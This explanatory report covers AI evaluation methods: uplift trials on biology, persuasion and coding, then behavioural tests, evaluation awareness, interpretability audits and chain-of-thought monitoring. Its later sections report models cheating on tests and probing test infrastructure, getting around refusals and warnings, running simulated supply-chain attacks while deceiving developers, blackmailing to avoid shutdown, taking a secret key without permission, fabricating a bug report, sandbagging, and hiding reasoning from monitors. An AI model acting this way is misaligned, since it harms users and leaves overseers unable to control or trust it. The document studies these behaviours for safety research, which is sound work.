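Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains on work done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices, using models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet. The experiment was less strict than Active Site's, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than being assigned at random, and a few found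 some of the test questions online. These flaws are unlikely to explain a fourfold gain. Mid-2025 models apparently helped beginners a great deal with answering difficult biology questions but much less with laboratory work.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is much easier to study than laboratory biology, because a conversation takes minutes and researchers can measure its effect immediately. The participants are the people the AI tries to persuade, so these experiments compare AI with human persuaders and don't measure uplift in the strict sense. That is the relevant comparison for a campaign deciding whether to replace its canvassers.

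The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), had 76,977 participants and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. It found that further training aimed at persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%. These percentages are relative to the original effect, not shares of people persuaded. Both methods increased persuasion more than making the model larger or tailoring its messages to the listener, but where they made the model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

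In June 2026, researchers from AISI, Oxford and other universities released a preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four preregistered experiments in which AI models or skilled people tried to persuade a total of 6,923 participants. The models included some from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

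| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion against control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions using a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

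The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers limited its replies to about the length and speed of a debater's. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes, which a face-to-face conversation would limit.

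In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants, unlike most voters, were also paid to keep reading. The experiments are strong evidence that AI outperforms experts in a single text conversation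 with a stranger, but they provide little evidence about elections, where people hear from many sides over months.

### Programmers who felt faster

METR's trial of experienced programmers remains a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, though as a measure of AI it is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, so every developer worked both with and without it. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. They actually took 19% longer with it. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers' own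 estimates implied about 50.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

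METR therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimates. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people who disliked the conditions. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a simpler design in which it chooses the tasks itself.

Surveys are easier to run, but they have the same problem that the first trial exposed. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more valuable their work had become with AI. METR's *Featured Research* gives a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times, with a warning that the size is doubtful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but that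 METR called these answers very weak evidence.

### What a question set can replace

Trials are slow, so evaluators often test models with sets of questions about hazardous subjects instead. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, built with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models answered most questions even when they recognised the possible danger.

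DualChem can do some things that a trial can't. Scale could test 30 models on the same questions, which would be too expensive with human participants, and the government can repeat the test for each new release. The questions are unpublished, which reduces the risk that models have trained on them. DualChem also tests safeguards directly, because evaluators want to see whether a model refuses or answers.

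The test is much weaker as a measure of uplift, although Scale's research lead said the project was partly studying the help a novice could get. A score of 67% would mean little uplift if a novice with a search engine could reach 60%, and a lot if the novice could reach only 10%. Even with that comparison, the test would not show whether the novice could understand the answer or carry it out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks based on raw data from routine laboratory work. These tasks are closer to practice, but the model still does them without a novice.

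A low score on such a set is therefore more informative than a high one, provided the evaluators tried hard to get good answers. A model that gets the chemistry wrong will probably not make a beginner competent, but getting it right does not show that the model will.

### The price of a trial

Based on average attendance, Active Site's participants spent a total of about 22,600 paid hours in the laboratory. Most uplift studies are far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, lists two Anthropic trials, one in a laboratory with eight participants and one with 30 experts. In a trial with eight people, one unusually able participant can change the result, but developers have still used small trials in deciding whether a model needs stricter safeguards.

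Researchers can't responsibly ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use safer tasks instead, and readers have to judge how well success at those tasks predicts success at making a pathogen. Active Site needed approval from an ethics board, and a panel of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing. One of its two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI developers, though the funders had no authority over the design. AISI doesn't share most transcripts from the persuasion experiments, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive models, but withholding them makes the work harder to check.

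Trials have spread quickly in less hazardous subjects such as education. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers that used randomised trials or similar methods to study the effects of AI in education, up from 20 in its review eight months earlier.

Even a well-funded trial can take so long that developers release newer models before its results are published. OpenAI released GPT-5 while Active Site's participants were still at work, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait that long. It could test each new model with a question set and run an occasional trial to learn how the scores relate to what people can do. For hands-on biology, this would require at least a second trial with the same tasks, stronger models, and enough participants to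 detect a doubling.

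## Tests of how models behave, and models that recognise a test

Question sets measure what a model can do when asked, and uplift trials measure what a person can do with its help. Neither shows much about whether a model will take a harmful shortcut that nobody asked for. A model that can break into a company's network may never try unless instructed, while a weaker model may try often and fail. Researchers call a model's tendency to behave in a certain way its propensity.

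Evaluators test a model's propensities differently from its capabilities. A single success, achieved without cheating, shows that a model has a capability, so evaluators try as hard as they can to elicit one. A propensity is the rate at which a model behaves in a certain way. That rate changes with the situation, and evaluators mostly want to know it for ordinary situations, so trying hard to elicit the behaviour can distort the measurement.

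### A task, a temptation and a count

Evaluators build a behavioural test by giving the model a task in a simulated workplace or network and adding a temptation or conflict, such as a forbidden shortcut or a rule that blocks the goal. They run the scenario many times, and a person or, more often, another model reads the transcripts and marks bad conduct. The result is the percentage of runs in which the model behaved badly.

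OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several such tests. In one, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model must find a hidden text, and planted a second hidden text in a system outside the assigned target. Reaching it was hard, but easier than solving the assigned problem. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had not built training exercises for this test, though it had penalised Astra for cheating on other tasks during training.

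Two of OpenAI's other tests measure how often a model tries to get around being blocked or warned. In one, a second model has just refused to let the tested model take an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model gets a warning or is denied access while doing office work. Sol looked for a way around this in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have been trained on them.

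Designers can also keep adjusting a scenario until models misbehave. OpenAI repeatedly revised one in which an agent with a browsing task finds a message board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Sol's figure depends partly on how much OpenAI revised the scenario.

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a dispute over such tests, including an Anthropic study in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail. Lynch, one of the researchers, described closing off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best. He said this didn't amount to telling the model what to do, because the model could always accept being replaced. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that the team had been very open that the study was a stress test and didn't represent normal use. That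 is a good defence of the claim that models can behave this way, but it doesn't show how often they will.

### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports how five models behaved in its ordinary cyber capability tests. AISI defined cheating as taking a shortcut to a task's goal by acting outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. It neither designed the tests to tempt models into cheating nor prompted them to cheat, but all five tried to.

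*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the gap between the highest and the lowest is probably real. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks that how a model is trained matters more than its ability.

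AISI used another language model to find the cheating attempts, and it may have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds. The rates also count all attempts found, most of which may have failed. AISI's staff check transcripts by hand before publishing a score, and as far as they know, no published score has included a successful cheat. METR had more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a time horizon for the model because it cheated.

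In one case, AISI misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept working on it and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

When AISI asked about suspicious or prohibited actions, the models did not reliably mention their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding of the rules. This finding is narrower than the claim at the start of Constantin's article that most of the models would not admit to having done anything wrong.

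The chain of thought was not a reliable guide either. Models often cheated without writing about it, and in some runs a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Evaluators therefore have to examine the actions themselves, which they can do long after a test. CAISI, for example, built a tool that searches its old transcripts for cheating.

### Attacks that nobody requested

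In several incidents in 2026, one of them during AISI's own testing, models attacked real targets when they were supposed to be completing a cyber exercise. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulation that AISI then built to find out whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so its actions could not reach a real system. The task was a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, because it wanted to see what the model would attempt.

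Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Because AISI counted completed attacks, GPT-5.5's result may mean that it was less skilled as well as more restrained.

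The headline of that article fits only a few of the runs. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before AISI's report, lists 60 attacks in 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clearer instructions removed nearly all the attacks, which suggests that Astra was mostly exploiting vague rules rather than defying clear ones. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, so the two counts probably rest on different scenarios or definitions.

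Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even though it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employee might also treat such a reply as approval, but hardly as permission to invent false identities and deceive other developers, as Astra did in some runs.

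### One model, many rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

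Gray Swan also sells testing to developers, which it advertises on its page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, and it worked with OpenAI on tests of GPT-6 Astra. The company told reporters that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results don't obviously favour its partners. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the new benchmarks, yet one of its models did worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content it was processing. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time. Still, an outside group should repeat the tests, because Gray Swan has a reason not to embarrass its customers.

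It would be wrong to set Gray Swan's 0.8% beside AISI's 7.8% to 14.1% and conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats a tenth as often as older models. Even the same model gets wildly different rates in different tests:

| Test | Conduct counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tests | Any attempt to cheat | 12.6% | Not included |
| AISI, simulated attacks | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
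| OpenAI, planted text | A substantial attack on a forbidden system | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI, refused action | An attempt to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI, warnings | An attempt to get round the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Apollo Research, simulated research | Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| OpenAI, staff's real coding tasks, replayed | An action that users would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

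Sol's rate runs from about 0.1% to 64%. Test designers choose how strong the temptation is, how clear the instructions are, whether safeguards stay on, and whether to count attempts or only completed acts. The models or people that judge the transcripts also differ in how strict they are.

Comparing two models within one test is much safer if both took it under the same conditions, but the result holds only for situations like the one tested. Astra did better than Sol in all the tests above that included both, except AISI's simulation, where Astra did worse, with a rate nearly five times Sol's.

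### When the model recognises the test

All these rates would be misleading if models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and test environments contain many clues. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to see what it could learn. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

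Evaluators usually measure awareness by searching a model's chain of thought for remarks that the situation looks like a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the share of test runs with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Recent models make them more often. OpenAI reports that when Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, the model voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At its highest effort, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. The 2025 and 2026 tests differed, so the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5 is better evidence of a rise than the comparison with the 2025 results.

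Invented numbers show how much this can distort a result. Suppose a model recognises half of its test runs as tests, and behaves badly in 1% of those and in 5% of the others. The test reports the average:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%

In real use there is no test to recognise, so the rate of bad conduct may be 5%. Suppose the next version recognises 90% of test runs and is otherwise identical. The test would measure a rate of 1.4%, and the developer could announce in good faith that bad conduct had fallen by more than half, though users would see no improvement.

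In this example, discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test would give the true figure of 5% only if the model always wrote down its suspicion. If it did so half the time, the remaining runs would give about 3.7%. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there, so a growing share of suspicion may go unwritten. Researchers also look for signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity.

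A model that believes nothing around it is real may instead act more recklessly. This is AISI's main reservation about its simulated attacks. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the 29.2% is weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. But before some of the real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated. A model that makes this mistake on the open internet could do real damage while believing its actions were harmless.

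### What no failures in 1,000 runs means

Some misbehaviour is so rare that a test of normal size may miss it. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If the true rate is 0.17%, a test of 1,000 runs would miss it about 18% of the time, and a test of 100 runs about 84% of the time.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with a test that found no failures, at the usual 95% confidence. That rate is about 3 divided by n. For 1,000 runs it is about 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Ten million uses is a small number for a leading model. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's internal agents alone produce several times as many transcripts in a week. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million,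 evaluators would need about three million runs without a failure.

Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats the test runs as a random sample of real use. Three million clean runs of one scenario would show almost nothing about a different one. OpenAI makes this point about Astra's perfect result with the planted text. The test covered only two forbidden services, during unusually hard exercises. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The card also reports Apollo's judgement that, given Astra's awareness and three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether its goals and conduct match what its developer intends).

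### Tests closer to real work

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. In 2025 AISI built coding scenarios, and four models did only about as well as guessing when telling them apart from AISI staff's use of a coding assistant. So realistic tests are possible, at least for coding. But those models are now more than a year old, and evaluators would have to repeat the check with each new model.

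A second approach starts from real tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. A simulator supplied the responses from files and other tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's for serious misconduct, defined as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and without asking permission, it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages. At Astra's rate, ten million such tasks would produce about 6,300 serious cases.

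The replays were fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original transcripts, which came from several models. Excluding cases where either model did so slightly increased Astra's advantage, from 53% fewer serious flags to 57%, so voiced awareness does not explain that advantage.

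A replay can only repeat the tasks people gave earlier models, and users may give a more capable model different and riskier ones. OpenAI also considers these results more useful for judging risks inside the company than among customers, whose tasks differ.

Evidence from actual use avoids both problems. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, for customers as well as staff. But monitoring finds a failure only once it has begun, and it depends partly on the model's chain of thought, which has become less informative. Evaluators can also use real incidents to decide what to test next, as AISI did for its simulated attacks. AISI believes it can greatly expand this method, but Help Net Security reports that AISI sees an urgent, unsolved problem in finding failures that no earlier model has shown.

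## Examining a model's internal workings

A model can misbehave without explaining why anywhere in its output, which includes its answers, actions and chains of thought. Researchers with white-box access can also record the numbers a model calculates as it produces each word. Interpretability is the attempt to make sense of those numbers.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it starts with a list of numbers that encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer updates the list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, and the model uses the final version to score every possible next token. Researchers call these lists activations. They change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

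A model's activations can contain information that it does not disclose. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied a model that acted on the user's gender but refused to disclose it. While the model refused, its activations contained strong signs that the user was female.

### From a recording to a cause

Anyone who can run a model's code can record its activations, which are lists of numbers, but a single number in a list rarely means anything by itself. A concept such as "France" usually corresponds to a pattern across the whole list, and many patterns overlap.

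The cheapest way to look for a pattern is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Researchers collect activations from examples that have some property, such as dishonest answers, and from examples that lack it. They then fit a formula that separates the two groups:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights for the probe, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability p that the property is present. The researcher has to choose the property in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) adds that a probe may pick up information the model encodes but doesn't use.

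Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. A person or another model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active and gives the feature a label, which is an interpretation and can be wrong. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

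Researchers can also trace how features lead to an output by estimating, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. They draw the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. If the prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the graph might run from "champagne" through "France" to "Paris". The graph explains only that answer, and the estimates are approximate.

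An intervention tests whether a pattern causes the behaviour. Researchers remove the pattern, strengthen it or swap it for another, then let the model continue. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, they found the pattern for soccer just before it answered "Soccer". After they swapped in the pattern for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

In another experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The swap changed the model's answers about the language without affecting its ability to write it.

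### The auditing game

These methods are easiest to judge when someone already knows the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model.

The researchers trained the model to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, had biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found this objective. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, while the other three also had its weights and training data.

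The game is good evidence that deeper access helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the activations, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a second game, in which the investigators had to find models that deliberately underperformed. They did not try sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long, and the researchers were divided on whether it would have helped.

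A planted flaw is also easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, whereas a flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely. When Gurnee and colleagues used a newer method to examine the model from the 2025 game, they found the words "reward" and "bias" in its activations even when it was answering an unrelated question, such as 17 times 23. They never found these words in a comparison model without the planted objective. A natural flaw would probably not show up so readily on unrelated questions.

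Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and then trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used only the model's outputs: it had another model write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue.

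Tools that used the model's internals did worse. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them. With one tool, which strengthened a pattern associated with honesty, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. A better investigator might get better results from the same tools, since the agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

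*Pando* (2026), another test with planted behaviours, helps explain why internal access matters only in some cases. When a model explained its behaviour faithfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any method that used its internals. Internal access helped only if the method identified the features the model's decision depended on. An auditor therefore needs interpretability most when a model's explanations are missing or false, but may not know in advance that they are.

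### A workspace of unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper that borrows from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness. The theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain run without awareness, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can use. The researchers looked for something in language models that serves the same function as this workspace.

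They started with concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. To find them, they calculated how a tiny change in an activation would affect the words the model produces, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one table of numbers, J, for each layer. The resulting tool, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation h into a ranked list of words:

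lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

J translates the activation into the form it would have at the last layer, and "norm" rescales it. W is the table the model uses to score possible next tokens, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts separates the words an activation generally makes more likely from those that happen to fit one prompt.

In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote only the sentence. The patterns that the lens can read accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but they influenced what the model could report much more than the rest did. When the researchers swapped only the readable part of one concept for that of another, the new concept reached the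 model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

When these patterns were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the patterns function as a workspace, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they called the finding a landmark but warned that, unlike a human mind, the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. The strongest support came from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the central results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer.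 He could not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because the model was weaker or because his team had made mistakes.

### Internal evidence before a release

Developers have begun to use these methods when they assess a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on the model's internals, which describes an experiment on evaluation awareness in which Anthropic suppressed the patterns associated with recognising a test and reran its behavioural tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

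Gurnee and colleagues later ran a similar experiment in which the same model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 ordinary runs and in 13 of 180 runs after the researchers suppressed patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". In most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good conduct did not depend only on recognising the test.

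Nanda is less convinced by this experiment. Suppressing the pattern for "fake" may only stop the model from writing the word, which would itself affect what the model does next. The result is still a good reason to distrust the original score of zero, but 13 in 180 is not a reliable estimate of how the model would behave in real use. The evidence changed how the test result should be read, but Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5.

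For a later model, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* reports experiments with features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Gurnee and colleagues also applied their lens to transcripts from that model's pre-release audit. In one, the model failed to find a software bug, so it decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception. A careful reader could probably have caught the fabrication from the model's actions, but reviewers could use the lens to decide which transcripts to read first.

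### What the methods miss

Every method covers only part of what happens inside a model. The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists. Behaviour that training has made automatic may bypass the workspace. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the workspace would be enough to detect a misaligned model.

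Nanda also expects many false positives, which matter more as the number of transcripts grows. Suppose a detector checks 50 million transcripts a week, the low end of Pistillo and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic's internal agents. If one transcript in 100,000 contains misconduct, that is 500 a week. A detector that caught all 500 but wrongly flagged one innocent transcript in 1,000 would also raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

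Explanations of activations can also be convincing but false. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the method's inventors warned that this objective does not force the description to be faithful.

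*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much this matters. Across 40 conversations, a monitoring model scored the true account of an activation against alternatives. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of itself that contained one to four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. The descriptions were good enough to identify an activation, but did not reliably show which claims about it were true. In November, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presented extensions of the method that reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, although training the system for too long could make some of those results worse.

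Evidence from inside models has changed few decisions that outsiders know about. Nanda defends the lens as useful mainly for suggesting explanations, which investigators then check by other means. In a case that impressed him, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and left them out of its answer without saying why. The lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggested that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. Nanda said he would not have thought of that explanation on first reading.

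This is a reasonable defence of the lens as a research tool, but a regulator could not treat its readings as proof. Outsiders rarely have enough access to a leading model to check them, though the interpretability company Goodfire has done an assessment at OpenAI.

### Why a chain of thought is incomplete evidence

A chain of thought is much easier to read than an activation, and on difficult tasks it often contains reasoning that the model needs. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can take before producing a token. It can take more steps by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. Nanda argues that this pushes models to write out their reasoning, especially on the hardest tasks, so a long and complicated plan is likely to appear at least partly in the text.

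A model can do short pieces of reasoning without writing them down, as the silent calculation of 3² − 2 shows. More capable models can do more of their reasoning between one token and the next, and Nanda doubts that monitoring chains of thought will work forever. A model's written explanation of its reasoning can also be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

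When a model writes out a plan to cheat in its chain of thought and then cheats, that is strong evidence of what happened. A chain of thought with no sign of cheating is much weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat, since AISI found models that cheated without writing about it.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by AISI in December 2026 and written by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Interpretability could partly make up for the loss. But Nanda warns that if future models do long stretches of reasoning in activations instead of text, their internal patterns may drift away from human language, and tools that translate activations into words may stop working.

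## Records of use and statistics on effects in society

An interpretability team examines a model on prompts it chooses. Developers also have records of what users typed, how the model answered and, when it worked as an agent, which files it opened and which commands it ran. These records can reveal uses and failures that tests miss. Outside researchers mostly can't read them, so they rely on surveys, payroll data and counts of published software.

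Neither developers nor economists can connect AI use to its effects. A developer can tell that somebody asked for help with a job application, but not whether they got the job. When a firm hires fewer graduates, economists can see the drop but usually don't know whether the firm used AI, or for what.

### Counting topics without reading the chats

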